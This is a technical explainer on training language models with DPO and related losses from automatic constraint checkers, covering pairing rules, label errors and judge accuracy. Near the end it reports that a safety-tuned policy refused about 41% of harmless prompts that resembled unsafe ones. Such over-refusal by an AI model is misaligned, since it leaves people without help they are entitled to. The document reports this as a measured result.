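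RLHF with a separate reward model often avoids this problem because the reward model underfits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the ideal reward for always-win labels is infinite there too, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model to underfit. Reinforcement learning on a checker's result avoids the problem more directly, since the designer picks a finite reward for a pass. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, describes DPO's main downside as its restriction to preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods can use any reward function, including a verifiable one. A checker's output is already a reward, and turning it into a ranking discards its size, which DPO then has to estimate from how consistent the labels are.

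### Losses with a finite target

Several losses restore a finite optimum. They are easiest to compare using the log-ratio gap

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

which is DPO's margin divided by β. In the two-output example, h is 0 at the start, and the KL-penalised optimum of 0.65 corresponds to h = 2.

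**Regression on the reward.** If the scores are known, the policy can learn to reproduce their difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta h - [r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)]\big)^2$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, this loss has its minimum at h = 2 and so recovers the 0.65. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains policies to match an explicit reward model in this way. It warns that the method needs a reliable reward model and proposes a pessimistic version that maximises the worst-case improvement across a family of plausible reward models. A checker's score has no fitting error, but someone still has to choose its scale. With Tulu 3's reward of 10 for a pass, the optimum in the example would again be practically 1.

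**IPO.** Identity preference optimisation is the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose. It maximises the plain probability of winning a comparison, in place of the log-odds, minus τ times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain win has a bounded value. The loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here τ plays the role of β and controls drift. With τ = 0.5, the target is h = 1, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the valid output's probability ends at about 0.40. With τ = 5, it would reach only 0.22. Unlike DPO, IPO penalises a policy that overshoots the target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as (βh − ½)², which has the same minimum but different gradients, so a learning rate tuned for one form may not suit the other.

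IPO sets the same target gap for every pair of outputs. A 50-word summary gets the same target gap over a 51-word summary as over a 500-word one, although a graded check would score the two longer summaries differently. When an output appears in several pairs, the targets can conflict, and the gaps the model learns are then a compromise. For example, if three outputs have a strict order and every pair occurs equally often, neighbouring outputs end up two-thirds of the target gap apart, and the best and worst end up four-thirds apart.

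**Label smoothing.** Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats a fraction ε of the labels as wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 1 − ε, as if the judge preferred the chosen output with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this gives the valid output a probability of about 0.95. If the checker makes no mistakes, ε no longer estimates an error rate and only sets how large a margin is enough. Matching the KL-penalised optimum would require ε = 0.27, which is equivalent to assuming that the word counter is wrong 27% of the time.

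All of these losses constrain only the gap between two outputs. Both outputs can still lose probability, as in likelihood displacement, and the probability of text unrelated to the pairs can change too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that both DPO and IPO did markedly worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks after training on a dataset of human preferences about dialogue, so a finite target does not prevent this kind of drift.

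### Ties and single labels

Checkers produce many ties. If a model satisfies a constraint 20% of the time and a developer samples two outputs per prompt, both outputs pass in 4% of cases and both fail in 64%. Standard DPO cannot use these tied pairs, which make up 68% of the total.

Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with two extensions of it that give ties a probability of their own. In the version based on Rao and Kupper's model from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold α. Writing m for the margin βh, the losses are

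$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{win}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-m-\alpha) + \text{constant}$$

The version based on Davidson's model from 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

$$P_{\mathrm{win}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{tie}} = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\, P_{\mathrm{win}}$$

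and uses the negative logarithm of each as the loss. The authors set α to ln 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good outputs tie half the time. In both versions, a win pushes the margin up and a tie pulls it towards zero.

Ties do not remove the infinite gap. The win loss still falls as m grows, so the probability of the valid output in the two-output example approaches 1 as before. Tied pairs do add information that always-win pairs lack. A tie between two valid summaries keeps their relative probability at the reference model's value, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto whichever valid text is easiest to reach. But it also keeps a bad valid summary as likely, relative to a good one, as it was under the reference model.

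The experiments come close to the checker setting because they used an automatic scorer. For Chinese-English translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 of each. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered translation quality at nearly every level of KL divergence and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The same pattern appeared more weakly in summarisation, where ties made up about 15% of the pairs. With the two tie losses, adding the tied pairs did not cause this drop in quality.

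*KTO* (2024) does away with pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only single outputs marked good or bad, which is what a pass-or-fail check returns. Let r be log(π_θ/π_ref) for an output and z a baseline, an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}} = \lambda_g\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bad}} = \lambda_b\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))]$$

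where λ_g and λ_b weight the two classes. A developer can raise λ_g when passes are rare. Prompts whose samples all fail still contribute, whereas DPO has no pair to learn from and GRPO no advantage to compute. Direct reward optimisation, which appears in work on 3D objects, also does without pairs.

However, KTO does not fix the drift problem. Training treats z as a constant, so in the two-output example the good label always raises the probability of the valid output and the bad label always lowers that of the invalid one. The probability of the valid output therefore moves towards 1 at any β, although the updates shrink as σ flattens, much as in DPO.

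### SimPO, ORPO and DPOP

Three other variants often appear as baselines, although they were designed for other problems. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, so that long outputs gain no advantage from their length. It also subtracts a fixed margin inside σ. This margin differs from IPO's target because SimPO's loss keeps falling after the policy passes it. ORPO drops both the reference model and the separate fine-tuning stage, and adds a term to the ordinary supervised loss that compares the odds of the chosen output with those of the rejected one. DPOP addresses likelihood displacement by adding a penalty to DPO's loss whenever the chosen output becomes less probable than under the reference model.

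For the two-output example, the optima are:

| Method | Setting | Probability of valid at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised objective, rewards 1 and 0 | β = 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Regression on the reward gap | β = 0.5 | 0.65 |
| IPO | τ = 0.5 | 0.40 |
| cDPO | β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 |
| DPO, tie losses, KTO, DPOP | any β | 1 |
| SimPO, ORPO | any | 1 |

IPO's finite optimum has not translated into better benchmark results. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by a reward model, so these labels were deterministic too. They measured how often the answers beat a baseline model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. DPO scored 25.1%, SimPO 25.9%, IPO 20.4%, KTO 17.4% and ORPO 17.3%, against 13.5% before training. IPO may have shown no advantage over DPO because the DPO run stopped long before the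 runaway mattered. The comparison also covers only one model on general chat, with no constraint checks.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a broader equivalence than the original DPO paper did. They show that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy whenever some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, even if the judge's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The finiteness condition excludes cases where the loss-minimising reward for some output is infinite. A checker that ranks by score always produces such a case, so the result does not apply to it, even with unlimited data.

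The proof also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* drops that assumption and shows that DPO then projects the true reward onto the rewards that the network can express, weighting each kind of pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the network cannot express the true reward, the result of training depends on the mix of pairs.

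*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three outputs, which could stand for summaries that meet one constraint (A), both (B) or neither (C), with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the outputs probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can favour A only at B's expense. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. With β = 5 and the labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model:

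| | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Optimum of the KL-penalised objective | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 |

In the second row, DPO has made the best output less likely and lowered the average reward, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward below its starting value. With always-win labels, a dataset containing only A-over-C pairs would push θ up without limit, driving the policy towards producing only A.

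This failure also arises with human labels. With a checker, though, developers can generate as many pairs of each kind as they like, so they choose the mix, and a careless choice can reverse the result.

The paper's repair, AuxDPO, gives every output in the training set an offset δ, learned together with the policy and no longer needed after training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AuxDPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma\big(\beta h_i + \delta_{c,i} - \delta_{r,i}\big) + \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{2n} \delta_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_j) \right\|^2$$

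The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Without the second term, they could absorb all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. The second term prevents this by restricting the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same offset. With offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and θ = −0.1, the implicit rewards plus offsets are 1, 2 and 0. These values fit every comparison, so the mix of pairs no longer matters.

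The experiments include labels much like a checker's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the correct answer served as the chosen output and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training. Afterwards its accuracy was:

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
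| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO's lead is larger when the training data come from a different dataset than the test pairs. However, IPO gained slightly more when a 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro pairs. The theory assumes a large β and Bradley-Terry labels generated from a finite reward, so it does not explain the gains on pairs where the right answer always wins.

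*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) concludes that, with limited data, DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, which keeps the policy too close to the reference model to make full use of the reward. The paper uses a chi-squared divergence in the penalty and shows that this permits a smaller β.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

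$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

The condition fails when the reference model gives the rejected output so much more probability that the reward cannot make up the difference. In the two-output example, the left side is −1.39. With β = 0.5, the right side is −2, so the condition holds. With β = 1, the right side is −1, so the condition fails, and the KL-penalised optimum gives the valid output a probability of only 0.40.

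But DPO also has its optimum at 0.40 when β = 1 and the labels favour the valid output 73% of the time. The two methods agree on both sides of the supposed boundary, as the proposition of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues implies, since it places no condition on the reference model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF prefers the rejected output in these cases. Their condition seems to identify when the shared optimum ranks a pair correctly, not when the two methods are equivalent.

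Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an extra margin inside σ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta h - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With γ = 0.1, the bracket adds 0.625 to the required margin and the optimum at β = 1 moves from 0.40 to 0.56, which makes the valid output the more likely one. For real text, 1/π_ref is extremely large, so γ would have to be tiny or the probabilities would have to be rescaled by length. CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, the best result in the comparison and 1.5 points above DPO. CPO does not protect against always-win labels, which also send its optimum to 1.

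A second argument in the paper matters more for checkers. Yang and colleagues argue that weak gradients can leave training stuck at a point where the loss has fallen but the policy still favours the rejected output. In the example, this means the valid output has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, but the weight can become small before the ranking flips. If the reference model gives the chosen output a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one and β is 0.1, then when the policy makes the two equally likely, the margin has already reached 5 and the weight has fallen to 0.007.

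A checker will produce such pairs whenever a constraint conflicts with what the reference model usually does, such as a 50-word limit for a model that nearly always writes 80 words. Training on always-win labels keeps moving the policy in the right direction on these pairs, but slowly. Stopping earlier therefore reduces the policy's drift on constraints it already meets, but makes it more likely to keep breaking the ones that were hardest for it.

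## How are constraint checks turned into training pairs?

To train a model to obey requests like the newspaper editor's, a developer first collects prompts with checkable constraints. The current model writes several outputs for each prompt, the checker tests every output, and a pairing rule determines which outputs to label chosen and rejected. The developer discards outputs that the rule can't rank, trains with DPO on the remaining pairs, and sometimes repeats the process with outputs from the new policy. The developer has the most choice in the pairing rule. The same check results can give three pairs under one rule and six under another, and two rules can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

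### Choosing prompts

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, generated 48,000 prompts without human supervision. They wrote code to test 23 constraints, such as a maximum word length or a closing one-sentence summary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct removed the constraints from existing prompts and wrote new prompts in the same style. After deleting near-duplicates, the researchers drew four, five or six compatible constraints for each prompt, and the Llama model worked them into the text. One prompt asks for a study guide to the American Revolution with its eighth sentence in capitals and exactly seven parentheses. Few students would ask for that, but a program can score any answer to it as the share of constraints met:

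$$R(y \mid x, C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} V(y, c)$$

where C is the set of constraints and V is 1 if output y passes constraint c and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary instructions contain many requirements that code can't test. *VerIF* (2025) describes a dataset of 22,000 instructions with constraints drawn largely from existing instructions and responses. Only 22.3% of the constraints concern length or keywords, which a short program can check. The other 77.7% concern format, content or style, and the dataset treats them as soft.

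A prompt's wording also limits how much its outputs can differ. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled several responses per prompt and found that poor instructions restricted both the best and the worst responses. If every answer to a vague request is mediocre, no pairing rule can produce a strong chosen output. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the weak prompts instead of discarding them.

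### Four summaries, five rules

Suppose the model writes four summaries of the hospital article, and the checker tests three constraints:

| Summary | Words | At most 50 words | Names Maria Okafor | Names Daniel Reyes | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 47 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| F | 58 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| G | 31 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| H | 44 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |

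Four outputs make six possible pairs. The next table shows which output each rule labels as chosen, with a dash where the rule forms no pair. The weighted rule gives three points for meeting the length limit and one for each name included, so E, F, G and H score 5, 2, 3 and 4. Length counts for more because an overlong summary won't fit on the page.

| Outputs compared | All met against at least one broken | More met against fewer | Pareto dominance | Weighted score |
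|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | E | E | E | E |
| E and G | E | E | E | E |
| E and H | E | E | E | E |
| F and G | – | F | – | G |
| F and H | – | – | – | H |
| G and H | – | H | H | H |
| Number of pairs | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

One rule pairs **a chosen output that meets every constraint with a rejected output that breaks at least one**. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) uses this rule to train a model that represents geographical questions as graphs, with five constraints that include having no cycles. The rule treats H, which lacks one name, the same as G, which lacks both.

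**More constraints met against fewer.** This rule uses more of the checker's results, but it labels F as better than G because F includes two more names, even though F is eight words over the length limit and G is within it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, describe such pairs as noise, because the rejected output can be better than the chosen one in some respects. They rebuild the pairs so that the chosen output meets every constraint.

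Under **Pareto dominance**, the chosen output must do at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. That excludes F and G, and also F and H, which each fail where the other passes. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for models that judge whether outputs follow instructions. They rejected ranking outputs by the share of constraints met because it creates ambiguous rankings. The Pareto rule still left some pairs ambiguous. For instance, two outputs may both break the length limit, one by five words and the other by 500, but a pass-or-fail table records both as failures. Human reviewers removed such pairs, along with pairs whose outputs differed greatly in style or writing quality, and kept 71.2% of the total.

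A weighted score ranks all six pairs in the example, but it puts F and G in the opposite order from the count rule. Changing the weights can reverse that order again. If each name were worth two points and the length one, F would score 4 and G would score 1. Pareto dominance doesn't depend on the choice of weights, because one output dominates another exactly when it scores higher under every set of positive weights. However, using only dominance gives the developer fewer training pairs.

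Both the count rule and the Pareto rule also label H as better than G. That teaches the policy to include Okafor's name, but it raises the log-probability of a summary that still breaks the editor's instructions. If the dataset includes the other pairs from this prompt, the pair that prefers E to H counteracts that increase, but no pair would do so if none of the summaries had passed every check.

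A developer can also create a pair by editing a failed output until it passes, rather than by comparing samples. The repaired version is then preferred over the original. Cutting eight words from F or adding Reyes's name to H gives such a pair. This rule can produce pairs even when every sample fails.

*AeroTherm-GPT* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these rules to train a model that writes simulation code for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. Each package of code must pass checks on its units, physics, numerical method, execution and audit trail. In the first kind of pair, the chosen package passes every check and the rejected one fails at least one. In the second, a repaired package is preferred to its earlier version. In the third, the packages are ranked by a severity-graded score.

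The checks run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. One numerical check requires

$$\frac{k\,\Delta t}{\rho\, c_p\, \Delta x^2} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

where k is thermal conductivity, ρ is density, c_p is heat capacity, and Δt and Δx are the steps in time and space. If the code gives k in the wrong unit, the result of this check means nothing, so the program doesn't run it. An early failure therefore leaves the later constraints untested, and a developer who counted only recorded failures would give a package that stopped at the first check the same count as one that stopped at the last. The complete system succeeded on 88.7% of tasks in the paper's benchmark, but it also searches for documents and repairs its code while it works, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of any type of pair.

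A repair can also make an output worse. Someone who shortens F might delete the reason for the hospital's closure, and the checker would still pass the result. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, keep a repaired output only if its score rises. A language model scores solutions to mathematical problems between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. They sample eight solutions to each of 450 problems, one for each of eight problem-solving strategies, and pair the best with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs. They leave out comparisons among the other seven because those would use training to rank inferior strategies. By the same reasoning, a developer would drop the pair in which H is preferred to G. A second stage adds 2,680 pairs of solutions that use the same strategy, and in most of these a repaired solution is preferred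 to an original.

Mohsin and colleagues prove that, at DPO's optimum, the difference in implicit reward between two outputs equals the difference in their scores. They assume that the higher-scoring output is labelled the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability. If it is always labelled the winner, the result doesn't hold, even if the scores are graded.

### Prompts that give no pairs

If all outputs for a prompt pass every constraint, the rules that compare samples cannot rank them. If every output fails at least one constraint, the strict rule produces no pairs, but the other rules may still produce one. Without E, for example, the count rule would keep two pairs, the Pareto rule one and the weighted rule three.

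If each output has a probability p of meeting every constraint, the chance that n samples give no pair under the strict rule is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts of mixed difficulty:

| Prompts | Chance that an output passes | No pair from 4 samples | No pair from 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | 95% | 244 | 132 |
| 400 medium | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 300 hard | 2% | 277 | 217 |
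| All 1,000 | 49% on average | 571 | 349 |

More than half the prompts yield no training pairs from four samples. If every prompt had the average pass rate of 49%, only about 125 would yield none. The average pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how much training data a set of prompts will produce. Sampling from several models may not help much, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that most models pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones.

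The surviving pairs are also unevenly spread across difficulty levels. Four samples yield an average of 3 strict pairs for a medium prompt, 0.57 for an easy one and 0.24 for a hard one. Medium prompts make up 40% of the total but supply 83% of the pairs, so the policy gets the least training on hard prompts, where it performs worst.

Training changes which prompts can supply pairs in the next round of sampling. Some hard prompts now produce an occasional pass and can supply pairs, while some medium prompts become easy and stop supplying them. Developers who repeat the process must also decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy. If they replace it, each round measures drift only from the previous round's final model, so total drift from the original model can keep growing.

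### What else a pair teaches

DPO trains on whole outputs, without information about which difference between them determined the label. In the pairs E over G and E over H, the chosen summary contains more names, but it is also longer. The policy could lower the loss on both pairs by writing longer summaries in general. The pair E over F favours the shorter summary, but a dataset with many missing names and few overlong outputs would contain few such pairs.

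Developers can check for this before training. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) compares each pair's label with a separate score for a property such as length. If the score favours shorter outputs but the chosen output is the longer one, the label and the score conflict. Counting these conflicts shows whether training on the data will make outputs longer or shorter. A conflict isn't always an error, since E had to be longer than H to include the second name.

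Style can cause a similar problem when the two outputs come from different models. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained three small chat models on several kinds of pairs, using the same 60,000 prompts. In some datasets both outputs came from one model, which wrote five answers per prompt, and a reward model supplied the best and worst. In others, Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B wrote one answer each. Either the reward model ranked these two answers, or the researchers always labelled Gemma's as chosen. For two of the three models, the table gives win rates against a GPT-4 model on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

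| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model's own outputs | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma outputs only | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral outputs only | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked by the reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same outputs, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The last two rows use identical texts. The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma changed the label on roughly 30% of pairs. Across this and two other chat benchmarks, always-Gemma training lowered six of these two models' eight scores. The trained models also picked up stylistic differences between Gemma and Mistral, such as emoji use. The comparison between one source and two is less controlled, because each single-source pair was the best and worst of five answers, while each mixed pair had only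 one answer from each model.

If a strong model writes most of the passing outputs and a weak one writes most of the failures, the policy can learn the strong model's tone even if the checker labels every output correctly. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues took all responses to each instruction from a single model.

Huang and Goyal propose a measure of pair quality, the *distance-calibrated reward margin* (DCRM), which compares the wanted difference with the total difference:

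$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here Δr is the reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, e is the number of token edits that turn one text into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The DCRM paper used a reward model for Δr, but a checker's score could take its place. Suppose E and H are the same text except for Reyes's name, with e = 5, p = 4 and a score difference of 1. Their DCRM is 0.231/10, or about 0.023. If G is a completely different text, with e = 40, p = 20 and a score difference of 2, the pair E over G has a DCRM of 0.381/61, or about 0.006. The pair in which the missing name is nearly the only difference therefore has the higher DCRM, despite its smaller score difference.

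Across their training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, stronger than that of reward margin alone (0.43), edit distance (−0.51) or probability difference (−0.55). Choosing pairs by DCRM from existing pools of answers raised Llama-3.2's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own outputs and from 19.4% to 21.7% with Mistral's. Llama-2's win rate stayed at 22.4% when pairs were reselected from its own outputs, perhaps because those outputs were already similar to one another. When the researchers removed the reward margin from the formula and chose pairs only for similarity, Llama-2's win rate fell to 14.8%.

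These experiments tested general chat, and a correlation of 0.59 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Closely matched pairs could also make likelihood displacement worse, though choosing pairs with few edits needn't, since Razin and colleagues found that edit distance doesn't predict displacement.

### Shared beginnings, contrast and difficulty

One way to remove unwanted differences is to give both outputs the same beginning. If they share a prefix u and continue with v_c and v_r, the prefix cancels from the difference in log-probability:

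$$\log \pi(u v_c \mid x) - \log \pi(u v_r \mid x) = \log \pi(v_c \mid x, u) - \log \pi(v_r \mid x, u)$$

The prefix's log-probabilities also cancel in the reference model's terms. The DPO update therefore comes only from the text after the split, although it can still change the prefix's probability through the shared weights.

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of producing pairs. In rejection sampling, the model writes N independent outputs and the researchers keep pairs with a specified high score and a specified low score. The alternative, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of partial outputs. From each partial text s, the policy proposes several continuations a, completes each one several times and scores the results. The search then follows the continuation with the highest value of

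$$Q(s,a) + c\,\Pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the value found so far, Π is a score from the policy, N counts visits and c sets how much to explore. The second term favours continuations that the search has rarely tried. Two continuations of the same partial text, one with a high score and one with a low score, then supply a pair with a shared prefix.

Kim and colleagues describe the gains from shared-prefix pairs as marginal but consistent, and the results varied less between training configurations. Tree search takes more computation, so a small gain may not justify it when sampling takes little. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the shared prefix, because the scores that guide the search include the model's evaluation of its own text.

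Shared beginnings may be more useful for agents, which take many actions in sequence. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends pairing single steps instead of whole runs. For example, two attempts might reach the same web page, where one sets a task's priority to High, as instructed, and the other sets it to Low. The pair would contain only those two actions. Pairing the full runs would also penalise every correct step in the failed attempt. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) splits a run at one point, continues each branch to the end and checks its final outcome. The training pair contains only the two actions at the split. Their labels reflect consequences that appear later, but a good action can still be labelled as rejected because of an unrelated mistake afterwards.

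Kim and colleagues also varied the contrast between the two scores. With five constraints, a pair scoring 5/5 and 1/5 has high contrast, while 5/5 and 4/5 has low contrast. High-contrast pairs generally worked better, but a mixture often worked best. The difference between the scores mattered more than whether the chosen output was fully correct, which weakens the case for the strict rule. Mohsin and colleagues also mix contrasts in their second stage, where 45% of the pairs differ by at least 0.30 on their scale, 30% by 0.15 to 0.30 and 25% by less.

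In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models trained on moderately difficult prompts generalised best, even to harder test prompts. The hardest training prompts produced few pairs, as the table of 1,000 prompts would suggest. But they were less useful even when the datasets were the same size, so the shortage of pairs can't be the whole explanation.

### When the labels are wrong

Checker errors do the most damage on hard prompts, where few of the model's outputs are valid. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 10% of invalid outputs and wrongly fails 10% of valid ones, and 20% of the model's outputs are valid. Then 18% of all outputs are valid and pass, while 8% are invalid and pass, so nearly a third of the chosen outputs are invalid. About 67% of the pairs correctly prefer a valid output to an invalid one, 32% contain two valid or two invalid outputs, and under 1% are reversed. If only 2% of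 outputs are valid, 84% of the chosen outputs are invalid. Sampling a hard prompt until an output passes therefore tends to select an invalid output that the checker wrongly passed.

Developers can test a checker on examples with known answers before using it. But if a language model writes both the checker and the examples, they can share a misunderstanding of the constraint.

For constraints that code can't test, developers often use a language model as the judge. Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges on 842 instructions with human-verified labels, and found them much better at recognising satisfied constraints than at detecting violations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many cases a judge finds with how many of its findings are right:

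| Judge | Satisfied constraints | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.801 | 0.151 |

An output passes if the judge misses its violation, so a weak judge would put many invalid outputs on the chosen side. The human score for violations is also well below 1, which suggests that some of these constraints are hard even for people to judge.

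In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) use a language model to record attributes of a prompt and each response, such as whether the prompt has a historical framing, whether it requests a method and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules then turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. Two responses form a pair only if the rules cover both and their verdicts differ. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored attributes without running the model again.

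A recomputable label can still be wrong if the model records the prompt's attributes incorrectly. For a question about how poison gas affected soldiers in the First World War, the model should record a sensitive topic, a historical framing and no request for a method. The rules then rank an informative answer above a refusal. If the model wrongly records a request for a method, the rules classify the answer as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, which reverses the pair. Because all responses share the prompt's attributes, this one mistake reverses every such pair from the prompt. An auditor can still find the mistake in the record and correct all the affected labels together.

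The model gave valid records for 192 of 200 human-annotated prompts. All eight failures came from self-harm prompts marked harmful, so dropping such failures from a dataset would remove examples from one of the most sensitive categories. Lyu and Rahmani then trained a policy on 465 pairs, with five random seeds. It refused 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts on average, but also 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. A pattern detector counted the refusals but did not test whether the remaining answers were safe or helpful.

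A language model that judges responses directly leaves no such record of intermediate decisions. Getting the same verdict repeatedly doesn't show that it is right, either. Lyu and Rahmani cite work in which two judges were highly consistent but severely biased by the position of an answer. Lyu and Rahmani also trained the same policy on labels from the rules and on labels from the language model acting as a direct judge. The rules had selected the pairs for both, so the experiment can't show which method would build the better dataset on its own.

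Errors are also common in preference data made without a checker. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five public DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the model's scores agreed with the chosen label in only 70 to 80% of pairs. A dataset of programming pairs had fewer disagreements, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. The reward model also makes mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. But the paper's mixture, selected using both reward scores and prompt quality, outperformed the best original dataset on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs.

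## Does it work for plans and controllers?

Training with DPO on a checker's rankings has improved driving plans, block-stacking plans and hardware code. The largest reported gain is for driving plans, but that study has the least independent test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), the driving study, replaced human annotators with a model checker in the same year that DPO appeared.

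### From driving steps to a controller

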